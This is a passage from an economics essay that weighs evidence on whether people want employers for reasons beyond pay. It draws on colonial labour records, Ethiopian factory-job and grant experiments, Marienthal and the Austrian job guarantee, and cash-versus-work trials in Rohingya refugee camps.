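| 1941–50 | 84.4% | 2.9% | 74 |
| 1951–65 | 90.0% | not recorded | 82 |

Workers also stayed longer. The share who had worked for the company for ten years or more rose from 12% in 1938 to 54.7% by 1950. Target workers would be expected to stay for less time as their pay rose. On the Rhodesian side, the mines did not need forced recruitment after the depression of the early 1930s because migrants came of their own accord.

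Several things changed at once, so higher pay was not the only cause. The depression left many people looking for any job. Union Minière made three-year contracts compulsory in 1927, which lengthened service regardless of workers' wishes. Taxes continued, and an increase in 1935 set off riots on the Rhodesian side in which mine police killed six people. Most Rhodesian miners still worked for some months and then went home to farm, so higher pay had not made them all permanent employees. Keese (2014), in *Slow Abolition within the Colonial Mind*, also warns against trusting officials' claims that forced labour had ended after the Second World War.

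Even so, these records are hard to reconcile with the idea that African workers had a few fixed wants and would leave sooner if paid more. The mining companies don't seem to have relied on that idea. In 1932 companies on both sides of the border agreed to coordinate wages, which makes sense only if a mine that paid more could draw workers away from the others.

### What the use of force shows

People who were compelled to work for wages may still have liked having an employer. Suppose a farmer's land brings him the equivalent of ten rupees a month, and he would give up one rupee to work under someone. His reservation wage is nine. A settler who offers six will still need a tax or the police to make him work. The history therefore shows only that any such liking was too weak to make up for the terms on offer, which were often terrible. John Ainsworth, a senior official in Kenya, told the 1912–13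 commission that labour was short because of low wages, bad food, filthy housing and ill treatment by overseers.

People may still have a mild wish for an employer, but this evidence rules out a wish strong enough to support the forecasts about automation. If people wanted employers enough to invent jobs they didn't need, at least a small, steady number should have volunteered for the plantations and settler farms, even at poor wages. Employers across two continents had every reason to notice such volunteers, yet they asked their governments for vagrancy laws, passes and taxes.

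They preferred to blame the shortage on laziness, which, if true, would also be evidence against an innate need for activity. Leys replied that men who shirked on settlers' farms worked hard enough at home, and that it was unreasonable to blame someone paid three farthings an hour for doing one farthing's worth of work. Leys was a campaigner, but A. R. Barlow, who knew the Kikuyu well, also said it was wrong to think that men did no work at home, and listed a husband's many duties. The taxes mostly moved people from one kind of work to another.

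Some people did work for wages willingly, and not only for the money. According to Tarus, many young Kenyans took jobs because wages made them independent of the elders. A son who farmed his father's land had no employer but still had to follow orders, so a job could give him more freedom.

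## Factory jobs and self-employment in Ethiopia and elsewhere today

Colonial governments pushed farmers into wage work by making it harder to live without it. Between 2010 and 2013, two economists in Ethiopia instead made it easier for some applicants for factory jobs to work for themselves, by giving them money to start a business. They gave other applicants the factory job. *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon, 2016) describes what both groups were doing a year later.

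### The experiment in five firms

The firms were a water-bottling plant, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe factory and a textile and garment factory. Each planned to hire a batch of unskilled workers and agreed to choose by lottery who got an offer. The 947 applicants were mostly unmarried women in their early twenties with about nine years of schooling. Two-thirds had not worked in the previous four weeks, and only 19% had ever worked in a factory.

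The lottery gave 304 of them a job offer and 285 a grant of about $300 with five days of business training. The other 358 got neither. Recipients could spend the grant however they liked. It was worth roughly a year's factory wages, since the jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day. The factory work week was 45 to 50 hours.

Of the people offered a job, 10% never turned up and another 20% quit within a month. By the end of the year 77% had left, and the firms had dismissed hardly anyone. Most of those who left did not move to another factory, and many had no other job to go to.

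| After one year | Neither | Job offer | Grant and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a factory or on a commercial farm | 20% | 32% | 9% |
| Hours of work a week | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Earnings a week, in birr | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Serious difficulty with everyday physical tasks | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.7% |

The grant raised earnings by about a third, or only about $1 a week. The job offer made no clear difference to earnings or hours, but it nearly doubled the share of people who had serious difficulty with tasks such as walking two kilometres or carrying 20 litres of water. The health finding rests on small numbers (15 people with a job offer and 10 with neither) and on self-reports, but it fits the workers' descriptions of the factories, where some people who handled solvents, pesticides or glue had fainted from the fumes.

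After a year, the people offered jobs were no less depressed or anxious than those offered neither a job nor the grant, and no better connected to family and neighbours, although a job is supposed to bring company, structure and status as well as money. Most had quit their jobs by then, so this is a weak test of what a lasting job would have done for them. The grant did improve mental health and satisfaction, perhaps simply because recipients had more money.

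### What the quitting shows

People who wanted to work for an employer for its own sake should have been slower to quit, especially with no other work lined up. Many of these workers lived with parents or a husband and could afford to wait. Some told researchers they would rather do odd jobs while they looked for something better.

But they had many reasons to quit besides having a boss. They described the work as difficult, badly paid and rigid, and only the rigidity has much to do with being told what to do. Someone who liked taking orders might still quit because the work made her faint. Leaving a factory also didn't usually mean becoming self-employed. People in the group that got neither offer spent about two-thirds of their working time in factories, on other people's farms, on building sites or in shops and offices, and less than a fifth on their own farms and small businesses.

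High turnover is also common where workers have few chances to work for themselves. Blattman and Dercon cite a turnover of 370% at the Ford Motor Company in 1913, so Ford had to replace the equivalent of its whole workforce almost four times that year. At an Apple supplier in eastern China, 92% of workers left within six months. Some of these workers presumably moved to other factories.

The grant is better evidence than the quitting, because it changed people's alternatives without changing the factories. It cut the share of people in factory work from 20% to 9%, even though they had all applied for factory jobs and so should have been keener on them than most. Kenyan villagers who received cash also moved from wage work to self-employment. But the Ethiopian grant came with business training and the researchers presented it as start-up money, which may have encouraged people to run a business.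 The grant also helped them hold out for better work, whether for an employer or for themselves.

Factory workers accepted almost a quarter less per hour than similar people in other work in exchange for more hours, so by Coase's test their lower pay isn't evidence that they were giving up money to have an employer. Other work was hard to get. People outside the factories, including those with little or no work, averaged 21 hours a week and earned 28 birr. People in factories worked about 23 hours more and earned about 26 birr more. Blattman and Dercon think that many took the jobs to get through a difficult period. Managers at the Ethiopian firms were reluctant to raise wages and could replace people who left with others who needed almost no training, whereas the English mill owners had to pay a premium to keep workers at expensive machines.

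### Five years later

In *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020) tracked down 84% of the applicants after about five years. The effects on earnings and the damage to health had disappeared. Only about one in six people were still in factory work, even among those who had won a job in the lottery.

Most of the new businesses had gone too. Of the people with grants, 78% had tried self-employment, mostly in the first year, but after five years they were hardly more likely to be self-employed than those without. Blattman and colleagues suspect that the businesses earned too little to be worth keeping. Some may have been a way of saving. Money in a savings account lost 15 to 20% of its value to inflation each year, so it made sense to buy stock for a stall and gradually spend the proceeds.

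This weakens the case that these young people valued independence highly. If they had, more of them should have kept their businesses even when a job would have paid somewhat better. But without knowing what each business earned, nobody can say how much income they would have given up by staying independent.

The people with grants continued to avoid factories, spending about four months in factory work over the five years, compared with more than nine for those who got neither offer. But they did work for other employers. They worked about six and a half hours a week in medium-skilled salaried jobs, such as office work, twice as much as those who got neither offer. This comparison was not one of the study's main tests, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If it is real, the grant helped people get away from a bad employer and later find a better one.

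A second experiment had a similar result. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, followed 687 women who wanted work in a new industrial park on the edge of Addis Ababa. The researchers helped a random two-thirds of them apply. Eight months later, those women were more likely to have a job than the rest and had incomes nearly 30% higher. After four years the gains had largely disappeared, and only 12% of the women who had received help and started factory jobs were still in one.

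### Are people happier without a boss?

If being directed by an employer is a burden, self-employed people should like their work more than employees do, even when they earn no more. Benz and Frey (2008), in *Being Independent is a Great Thing*, conclude that they do. In Frey and Benz's 2003 working paper of the same title, self-employed people scored higher than employees on job satisfaction by 0.21 points in West Germany and 0.41 points in Switzerland, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.21 points in Britain on a scale from 1 to 7.

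These gaps are small. Workers' scores in each country typically differed from the average by between 1.4 and 2 points, so the gaps are only a tenth to a quarter of the ordinary spread. But the raw figures may understate the benefit of independence if the self-employed have worse pay and hours. Frey and Benz cite research by the economist Barton Hamilton, published in 2000, which found that the self-employed tend to earn less than similar employees. To allow for this, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is

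*J* = *a* + *bS* + *cY* − *dH*

where *J* is job satisfaction, *Y* is income, *H* is hours of work, and *S* is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for employees. The number *b* is then the difference in satisfaction between a self-employed person and an employee with the same income and hours. It was positive in all three countries. Employees also tended to be less satisfied the larger the organisation they worked in, as one would expect if they disliked being at the bottom of a long chain of command.

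Frey and Benz thought it unlikely that the gap arose because cheerful people are more likely to start businesses. The same people answered the German and British surveys year after year, which makes it easier to separate their temperament from their circumstances.

A different kind of self-selection is harder to rule out. Only about a tenth of workers in these countries were self-employed, and they presumably included many of the people who most dislike having a boss. If a man who hates taking orders is happier after opening his own garage, that doesn't show that his former workmates would be happier doing the same. People whose businesses fail, or who can't stand the worry, also tend to go back to jobs, so they are no longer counted among the self-employed. The surveys therefore provide good evidence that some people like independence enough to give up income for it, but little evidence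 about everyone else.

Having no boss may be only part of why self-employed people are more satisfied with their work. Frey and Benz mention a study which found that the self-employed liked their work more because it gave them autonomy and flexibility, made better use of their skills and, to some extent, made them feel more secure. Some of the self-employed also have employees, and may enjoy giving orders as much as having no boss.

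Many employees say they would like to leave their jobs and become self-employed. Binder and Coad (2014) note that many people find becoming their own boss highly attractive, although the self-employed usually earn less. Binder and Blankenberg (2021), in *Self-employment and Subjective Well-being*, attribute the wish to the autonomy and flexibility of self-employment. Many of the Ethiopian applicants, perhaps a majority, also hoped to run a business one day.

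Such answers are evidence against the idea that nearly everyone wants an employer, but they are a poor guide to what people would choose. Someone who says she would rather work for herself may be picturing a busy shop, and the questions seldom specify what she would earn. The Ethiopians who received grants had a chance to work for themselves, and most who took it had stopped within five years.

### Self-employed for want of a job

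A little under half of the world's workers are self-employed, and some would rather not be. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) found a way to estimate how many without relying on what people say. They studied 60 villages in Odisha, eastern India, where men often take farm or building jobs for a day or a few days at a time and spend other days on their own plots or businesses.

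In some villages, the researchers hired about a quarter of the men who did such casual work and sent them to jobs elsewhere for two to four weeks. In the others, they hired between one and five men. They then watched the men who stayed behind. If those men were self-employed by choice, local employers would have to raise wages to fill the vacancies. If they were self-employed only because they couldn't find a job, they would take the vacant jobs at the old wage.

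The answer depended on the season. In busy months wages rose by 5% and local employment fell by 22%, which suggests that few men had been waiting for work. In slack months neither wages nor the total amount of wage work in the village changed. The men who stayed behind took over the absent men's jobs, and their wage work rose by 38%. Among those who had signed up for an outside job but not got one, self-employment fell by 24%, then returned to its previous level when the hired men came home.

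Breza and colleagues conclude that in slack months, these men did at least 24% of their self-employed work because they could not find a job. The effect was larger on small farms, where owners cut the work they did on their own land by 64%. An ordinary survey would have missed this, because a man who minds a stall while he waits for a job counts as working. When the researchers used the questions from official surveys, unemployment in slack months appeared unchanged.

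This is good evidence that a high rate of self-employment doesn't mean that people love independence. The 24% figure may not apply to other people, since it comes from men who already did casual wage work and had signed up for more. Established shopkeepers might have stayed in their shops. But according to NBER's *Unemployment in Informal Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, a summary of this and related research, many of the lessons are likely to hold in other poor countries.

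It is much weaker evidence that the men wanted an employer. Suppose a villager's stall brings in 100 rupees on a slow day and a farmer offers him 250 to dig a ditch. He gains 150 rupees by accepting, so he should take the job even if he would pay 100 to avoid taking orders. The experiment shows that these men preferred the job with its wage, but it doesn't show that they preferred taking orders. They also agreed to take orders for only a few days at a time.

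The appeal of long-term jobs is harder to explain by an immediate need for money, because people seem to value them for more than the next day's wage. According to research that Blattman and Dercon cite, young Ethiopians prize jobs with long contracts, particularly office jobs in private firms and the government. Applicants for a government post may want the salary, security, status or easier work, so a long queue for it doesn't show which of these they want.

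Queues for a job may not show that people want to keep it. In the Ethiopian experiment, most of the people who were given factory jobs quit, although the researchers had earlier seen young people queuing for such work all over the country and had assumed the jobs were scarce and widely desired.

### Putting a price on security and direction

Knight's idea that a wage is partly insurance would explain why people like being their own boss but also seek secure jobs. They may want a steady income and dislike being told what to do, but find that employers offer the income only to people who take orders. A villager with an unreliable stall gains enough from the insurance to take a job, while a prosperous garage owner gains less and stays independent. The office jobs that young Ethiopians admire may offer the most security for the least unpleasant supervision.

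These cases fit Knight's theory but don't prove it. The Indian villagers may have taken whatever paid best that day, and some people may like independence while others don't. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to offer guaranteed pay separately from work under an employer's direction.

They could do this by offering the same work in four forms. Suppose a woman sews shirts at home, chooses her own designs and hours, and earns 100 a day on average, with good days and bad. The researchers ask for the lowest average daily pay she would accept under each of the other arrangements. They then carry out one of her choices for real, so that she has a reason to answer honestly. Her answers might be:

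| | She decides | A manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pay varies | 100 | 112 |
| Pay is guaranteed | 85 | 92 |

She would give up 15 a day for a guaranteed income when she is in charge. She wants an extra 12 to take orders when her pay varies, but only an extra 7 when it is guaranteed. In symbols, her reservation wage is

*R* = 100 − 15*G* + 12*D* − 5*GD*

where *G* is 1 if the pay is guaranteed and *D* is 1 if a manager decides. The last term measures how much a guarantee reduces her dislike of direction. Knight would have expected some reduction.

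She would switch to an ordinary job for 92 a day, 8 less than she earns now, so comparing only that job with her present work would hide her dislike of being directed. If she wanted an employer, the figures in the right-hand column would be lower than those in the left.

Guaranteed pay without a manager is the hardest arrangement to offer, because a self-employed seamstress could stop sewing and still collect the money. The researchers could instead insure her against bad luck but not against idleness, for example by topping up her income whenever sales fell at other sewing businesses nearby. She can't affect those sales by working less.

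They should also let her try each arrangement for a few weeks before she states her price. Most of the Ethiopian applicants had a vague idea of factory work when they applied, and some did not learn what it paid until the firm hired them.

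## People deprived of work: Marienthal and a Rohingya refugee camp

Most of the Ethiopians who left factory jobs quit by choice. People who lose their work against their will reveal more about what a job provides besides pay. The most famous study of them comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile mill until it closed around 1930, during the Great Depression. In the winter of 1931–32, a team led by three researchers from Vienna, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied how the villagers were living. Their book, *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal"), came out in 1933.

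### A village without its mill

Marienthal had about 1,500 inhabitants, and nobody had a regular job in roughly three-quarters of its families. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and counted how often they stopped. Women walked faster than men. Most of the men stopped at least twice, while most of the women stopped once or not at all.

Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the villagers had much more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers also asked people to write down what they did each hour. Many men could remember little besides getting up, eating at midday and going to bed. One man's only account of his late morning was that noon came round in the meantime.

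If people had a strong need for activity, these men should have found more to do. They had free books, free time and plenty of company, yet they did less than before, even of the things they used to enjoy. They weren't completely idle, since many families grew vegetables or kept rabbits. They were also poor, worried and often badly fed, any of which can reduce a person's energy. So Marienthal doesn't disprove a need for activity, but it suggests that the need is easily suppressed.

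The women had lost their wages, but their time sheets were full of cooking, mending and childcare, and their families plainly needed them. Some still wanted their jobs back. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one who said that returning to the factory "would be the happiest day of my life". She wanted to return not only for the money but also because she didn't feel really alive alone within her own four walls. She seems to have missed company more than activity or usefulness, and she didn't mention missing supervision.

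### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's reply

Jahoda later developed a theory of why losing a job does so much damage. A job's manifest benefit is pay, which is why people take it. She also listed five latent benefits, which a job provides without anyone intending them. It gives the day a structure, which the men of Marienthal had lost along with their sense of time. It brings people into contact with others outside the family, as the woman at home had noticed. It also involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society, and keeps them active whether or not they feel like it. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, quote her description of these as "deep-seated needs".

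Jahoda's five benefits of employment don't include satisfying a wish to take orders. Her theory comes closest to such a wish in its emphasis on compulsion. She thought a library or a club can offer company and activity but can't make anyone turn up, as a job does. This resembles Clark's theory that weavers accepted factory rules because they lacked self-control. But compulsion can come from other sources, such as a choir with a concert next month or a child who has to be at school by nine. Jahoda also thought no other institution in modern societies combined all five benefits as effectively as employment. Even if she was right about modern societies, people in a different society might get the same benefits in other ways.

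The British psychologist David Fryer objected in the 1980s that the theory makes people seem too passive, as if they can't cope when nobody organises their day. He thought that people normally make plans and pursue their own goals, and that unemployment harms them by making them poor and unsure of the future, which prevents them from planning. A man who doesn't know whether his benefit will last the winter may see no point in starting anything. In 1984 Fryer and Roy Payne described 11 unemployed people who were short of money but coped well because they were busy with their own projects. Fryer and Payne had deliberately looked for such people, so their study shows that people can live well without a job, but not that this is common.

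Jahoda would expect someone who lost a job but kept the income to suffer nearly as much as someone who lost both, unless something else supplied the latent benefits. Fryer would expect a secure income to prevent most of the harm.

The original study partly supports Fryer. The researchers classified families by attitude and compared their average monthly income per person. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings, resigned families had 30, those in despair had 25, and apathetic families had 19. Most of this money came from relief payments, so apathy is unlikely to have caused much of the difference. But even the unbroken families were poor, and nobody in Marienthal had lost a job and kept a full income, so the researchers couldn't observe how people fare when they lose only the latent benefits.

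### What job loss does now

Later studies in many countries have found that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives and have worse mental health than people with jobs, but some of them may have lost their jobs because they were already depressed. Studies of plant closures help rule this out, because healthy workers also lose their jobs when a factory closes. According to Chan and colleagues, such studies provide strong evidence that losing a job causes the harm. They also report that the harm is larger than the fall in income can explain and grows the longer people are out of work.

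In a 2012 study of Danish plant closures, the economists Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen estimated that losing a job also raised men's risk of dying by 79% in the first year. If 20 out of 10,000 such men would normally have died in that year, about 36 would have died after losing their jobs. The effect shrank over time.

Daily mood holds up better. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people's feelings from hour to hour often remain stable while their life satisfaction falls. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found a likely reason in a German study published in 2010. Unemployed people felt somewhat worse than employed people while doing the same things, but they spent less of the day on unpleasant ones. Average mood over a day is

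*M* = Σ *t* × *m*

where *t* is the share of waking time that a person spends on an activity and *m* is how good it feels. Suppose an employed woman works for half of her waking hours at a mood of 5 out of 10 and spends the other half on leisure at 8. Her average is 6.5. If her unemployed neighbour has only leisure, but worry reduces her enjoyment of it to 6.5, they have the same average.

If working for an employer satisfied an innate drive, we might expect people to enjoy it while they did it, as they enjoy eating when hungry. The stability of mood suggests that, for many people, work is among the less pleasant parts of the day. Unemployed people do lose satisfaction with how their lives are going, but that satisfaction depends partly on what they and others expect of an adult. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that unemployed people can feel better once they reach retirement age, even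 if their income and daily routine stay the same. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from the norm that adults should work.

The harm is real even if the norm causes it. If a man dies in the year after his factory closes, his death matters just as much if the cause was shame or drink rather than a thwarted instinct. But if the norm causes much of the harm, then the effects of one person losing a job are a poor guide to what would happen if nearly everyone lost theirs.

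### A job guarantee in the same place

Ninety years after the Marienthal study, the public employment service of Lower Austria tried the reverse experiment. From October 2020 to March 2024 it guaranteed a job to anyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Participants first had to attend about eight weeks of training. They could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, childcare and renovation. The jobs paid the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Participants could decline a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who got an offer after the training did so.

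Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs who were similar in age, sex, health, education, and previous benefits and unemployment, then chose one of each pair at random to start first. The first group began work in December 2020 and the second in April 2021. In February 2021, the first group had jobs and the second had just begun training. The table shows their results, adjusted for differences in background. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

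| February 2021 | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in employment since the programme began | 53% | 6% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| All benefits of work, including pay | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 |

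Among the benefits of work, the largest improvement was in financial strain, as Fryer would have expected. Social recognition also clearly improved, and activity probably did. The improvements in time structure, shared purpose, social contact, depression and anxiety were small enough to be due to chance. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

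Not everyone in the first group had a job the whole time, so these averages understate the effect of a job on those who had one. If employment caused the whole difference, its effect on the combined score is about 0.23 (0.108 ÷ 0.464).

Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no guarantee. In 2022, the participants' combined score was still higher, at 0.65 against 0.52. This comparison is less reliable, because only about 30% in the other towns answered the survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl.

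In February 2021, people in the second group did not yet have an employer, but they already reported higher social status than people in the other towns, and more improvement in their well-being. The training may have helped, but it had barely started. They may simply have felt better because they could look forward to a secure income, which is how Fryer's theory would explain it.

Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the extra days were in jobs the programme paid for, although unsubsidised employment also rose, from 169 days to 198. Long-term unemployment fell below 1% of the working-age population in the local postal area, and short-term unemployment didn't rise, so the guaranteed jobs don't seem to have displaced others. People in Gramatneusiedl left short-term unemployment faster than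 people in the comparison towns, so the prospect of a guaranteed job doesn't seem to have stopped them looking for work. Public spending on each participant rose by 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month. Until the end of 2022 the extra cost was higher, at €388 a month, but participants' incomes rose by about the same amount.

The programme worked well, but it can't show that people want an employer. Participants who accepted a job gained almost €400 a month, which could alone explain why they accepted. The social enterprise was also an unusually considerate employer. It fitted tasks and hours to people's health and other commitments, and invited them to propose their own projects, including a furniture workshop and a cycle path. Participants got money, activity, recognition and some choice over their work at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

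### Paid work in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues separated the effect of having a job from the effect of the money it brings. They ran their study in the camps in Bangladesh that house Rohingya refugees, most of whom fled mass killings by Myanmar's army in 2017. The refugees can't legally take a job in Bangladesh, and checkpoints make it risky to look for casual work outside the camps. Only about one in ten of those in the study had worked in the previous month, and 78% showed signs of depression. Many asked the researchers for *haather kaaj*, which literally means something to keep the hands busy.

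The researchers recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, and randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey. The work group received 150 taka a day for a job that took an average of three days a week, so they also earned about 450 taka. That weekly sum was more than twice what people had in savings on average.

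Four times a day, workers walked around their part of the camp and recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, putting marks under pictures of people praying, napping or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers the information would help charities provide better services. Everyone offered the job accepted it, and each week at least 98% completed their sheets.

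The main outcome was an index of seven measures: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, feeling in control of one's life, and feeling secure about the present and future. For each person, the researchers estimated

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*W*

plus adjustments for the person's score at the start and for background. Here *C* is 1 for someone in the cash group and *W* is 1 for someone in the work group. The effect of cash is then β₁, the effect of paid work is β₂, and the value of the job beyond its pay is β₂ − β₁. The estimates were 0.06 for cash, which could easily be chance, and 0.21 for work. The job was therefore worth about 0.15 more than the money alone, a difference much too large to be chance.

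The part-time job counting neighbours reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). In the same camps, a year of weekly counselling for mothers reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Before the experiment, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were more depressed than other refugees by 0.26 standard deviations, slightly more than the reduction from the job.

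This is strong evidence against the view that jobs matter only for their pay. Money also mattered for at least one of the seven measures, life satisfaction, which rose by 0.23 standard deviations in the cash group and 0.29 in the work group, a difference that could be chance. Cash did little for most of the other measures. But a small payment for eight weeks doesn't give anyone a secure future, so Fryer could reply that the experiment didn't test what he had in mind.

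### How many would work for nothing?

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, using a method that gave the workers a reason to answer honestly. Those who would work for nothing could then either do the job unpaid or skip it and receive a fee for answering a short survey at the end of the week.

The best-known result is that 66% would give up cash to continue working for free. This figure is from the abstract of Hussam and colleagues' published article, but it doesn't match the more detailed results. In the working paper's introduction, 69% would work for no pay, and 77% of those would also turn down 200 taka, which makes 53% overall. In a later section, 97% wanted the extra week, 73% of those would do it for nothing, and 78% of those would turn down 200 taka. That makes 71% overall who would work unpaid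 and 55% who would also turn down the 200 taka.

Innovations for Poverty Action's project summary, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, gives 66%, 69% and 77% without explaining why they differ. The size of the fee varied at random, so the 66% may include people who turned down less than 200 taka, but this is a guess. A safer summary is that about 70% would work for a week without pay, and a little over half would also give up 200 taka to do it.

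Even the lower figure is remarkable for people this poor. The choice was real, and 99% of those who wanted the extra week did the work. Some may have hoped to please an organisation that could offer jobs later, although the researchers told them there would be no more jobs. The researchers also gave a random half of the participants certificates to show future employers. These made no difference to workers' well-being, so hopes of a later job probably explain little of the job's benefit.

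By Coase's test, more than half of these workers had a reservation wage below zero. But the test compares working for an employer with doing the same work independently, and the refugees' alternative was a week without the job. The 200 taka they gave up was therefore a price for the whole job, including the walking, the purpose and the change from an ordinary day. Nearly half of the workers wouldn't pay it. That is a large minority if nearly everyone is supposed to have an innate wish to work for an employer, especially since the job was so light.

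### What made the job valuable?

The researchers looked into why the job helped. Workers felt worse with each day since they had last worked, so being employed in name wasn't enough. Structure didn't seem to matter much, since workers who received a calendar of all their workdays in advance fared as well as those who learned their schedule week by week. Workers talked to only slightly more people than the cash group did, and the extra conversations tended to happen on their days off.

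The need for activity gets less support than expected. Refugees who had been idle for more of the day before the experiment didn't benefit more from the job. The cash group also wasn't shut in an empty room, as the students in the idleness experiments were. Before the study, men typically spent about three hours a day socialising, mostly at tea stalls, and two and a half hours doing nothing, so the job evidently gave them something that socialising did not.

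The strongest clue comes from how people rated themselves within their families. The researchers asked them to give the most valuable member of their family a 10 and then rate themselves. Men in the work group rated themselves higher than men in the control group, while men in the cash group seemed to rate themselves a little lower. Among women, cash and work had almost the same effect on this measure. On the overall index, men gained 0.23 from work and 0.05 from cash, while women gained 0.17 and 0.09, but this difference between men and women could be due to chance.

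These results fit a need to be useful, particularly to one's family. They are equally consistent with the norm to work, because Rohingya men are expected to provide for their households and women mostly are not. A man may feel like a provider when he earns money but like a charity case when he receives it for almost nothing. The need to be useful alone doesn't easily explain why the women benefited so little more from work than from cash. Perhaps they already felt useful at home, as many women in Marienthal probably did, but the study included too few women to be sure.

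### Was it having an employer?

Hussam and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that having an employer was part of the benefit. They point out that the task was so simple that the refugees could have organised something similar themselves. Since the refugees didn't, they infer that working "in the service of an employer" gives a task particular value.

This inference is weak because counting one's neighbours is useful only if somebody wants the numbers. A refugee who tallied napping neighbours, with nobody to give the tally to, would be in much the same position as the MIT students whose sheets went into the shredder. In this experiment the charity was both employer and customer, so the refugees may have valued having someone who needed their work, without caring whether the charity also told them how to do it.

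The difference between the work group and the cash group can be written as

0.21 − 0.06 = *a* + *u* + *d*

where *a* is the value of being active, *u* is the value of being useful or earning one's own money, and *d* is the value of being under direction. The experiment gives only the total. If *a* were 0.05 and *u* were 0.15, *d* would be minus 0.05, and the refugees would have been better off doing an equally useful job without a boss. If *a* and *u* were both 0.05, *d* would be plus 0.05. Both sets of numbers fit the results equally well.

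To find *d*, researchers would need a group with money and useful activity but no employer. For example, they could give some refugees 450 taka a week and materials to grow vegetables, sew clothes or teach children, and let them choose among these activities. The table shows what each arrangement provides.

| Group | Money | Useful activity | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Very little | No | No |
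| Cash | Yes | No | No |
| Paid work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grant for one's own project | Yes | Yes | No |

The first three groups come from the original experiment. A companion study added unpaid work, but neither study included the last group. Many refugees couldn't easily have created such a project themselves. About two-thirds had done farm work in Myanmar, and they now had no land or cattle. They were choosing between this job and a day with very little useful to do, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that they would have preferred an employer to a farm.

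The job also involved very little direction. Workers chose which neighbours to observe, and nobody watched them work. They could lose a week's pay only if they had done the work incorrectly for three weeks in a row, and they could not lose the job. The World Bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment* says the job was less physical and closer to home than the public works that poor countries usually offer, such as repairing roads and dams. If the researchers had offered ten hours a day under a foreman, the refugees might have valued the job much less. The Ethiopian factories show that people can quickly leave a job they had applied for.

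The unpaid group provides the most direct evidence so far about direction. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Employment on Partnerships*, report that paid work improved well-being significantly more than either unpaid work or cash alone. If direction or activity mattered most, unpaid work should have helped nearly as much as paid work. People seem to have valued the combination of doing something useful and being paid for it. Many workers said they would continue without pay, which seems to conflict with this, but they had already earned eight weeks' wages and were agreeing to only one more week.

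Hsu and colleagues' main experiment tested a similar job in 1,080 Rohingya households. They gave six weeks of paid work to either the husband or the wife in randomly chosen couples. The benefits were smaller than in the first experiment, at 0.11 standard deviations for the men who worked and 0.09 for the women, although 95% of the women had never had a paid job in Myanmar. These participants were less depressed to begin with, so they may have had less room to improve.

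The wives of the men who worked also felt better, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were 30% less likely to say that their husbands had physically threatened them in the past month. These women had no employer, so their improvement must have come from the extra money or the change in their husbands. Women's jobs brought in the same money but had no such effect on their husbands' well-being, which again suggests that much of a job's value depends on who is expected to have one.

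Fifteen months later, the researchers returned to the households in which one spouse had worked. They offered each spouse another week of paid work, to take or pass to the other, and varied the pay to measure how strongly each preferred one option. Men who had had the job before wanted it themselves unless their wives would earn at least 63% more. Men whose wives had had the job usually preferred that their wives take it again, and on average would give up 28% of the basic wage for that.

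If these men had a strong innate wish to work for an employer, we would expect most of them to have wanted the job for themselves. Instead, their preference depended heavily on which spouse the researchers had happened to choose for six weeks of work more than a year earlier.

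## People given money: lottery winners and basic income trials

The refugees who received cash without work got it for eight weeks, too little to secure anyone's future. A large lottery prize can support its winner for life. Winners don't have to give up a job to collect it, and chance decides who wins and how much. We would expect big winners to quit if people have jobs only for the money, and most of them to stay if nearly everyone wants to work for an employer.

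Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89% of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies, and they take this as a sign that work has value beyond its pay. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The underlying research supports a much weaker conclusion than that nearly nine in ten multimillionaires kept their jobs.

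### Who quits after winning

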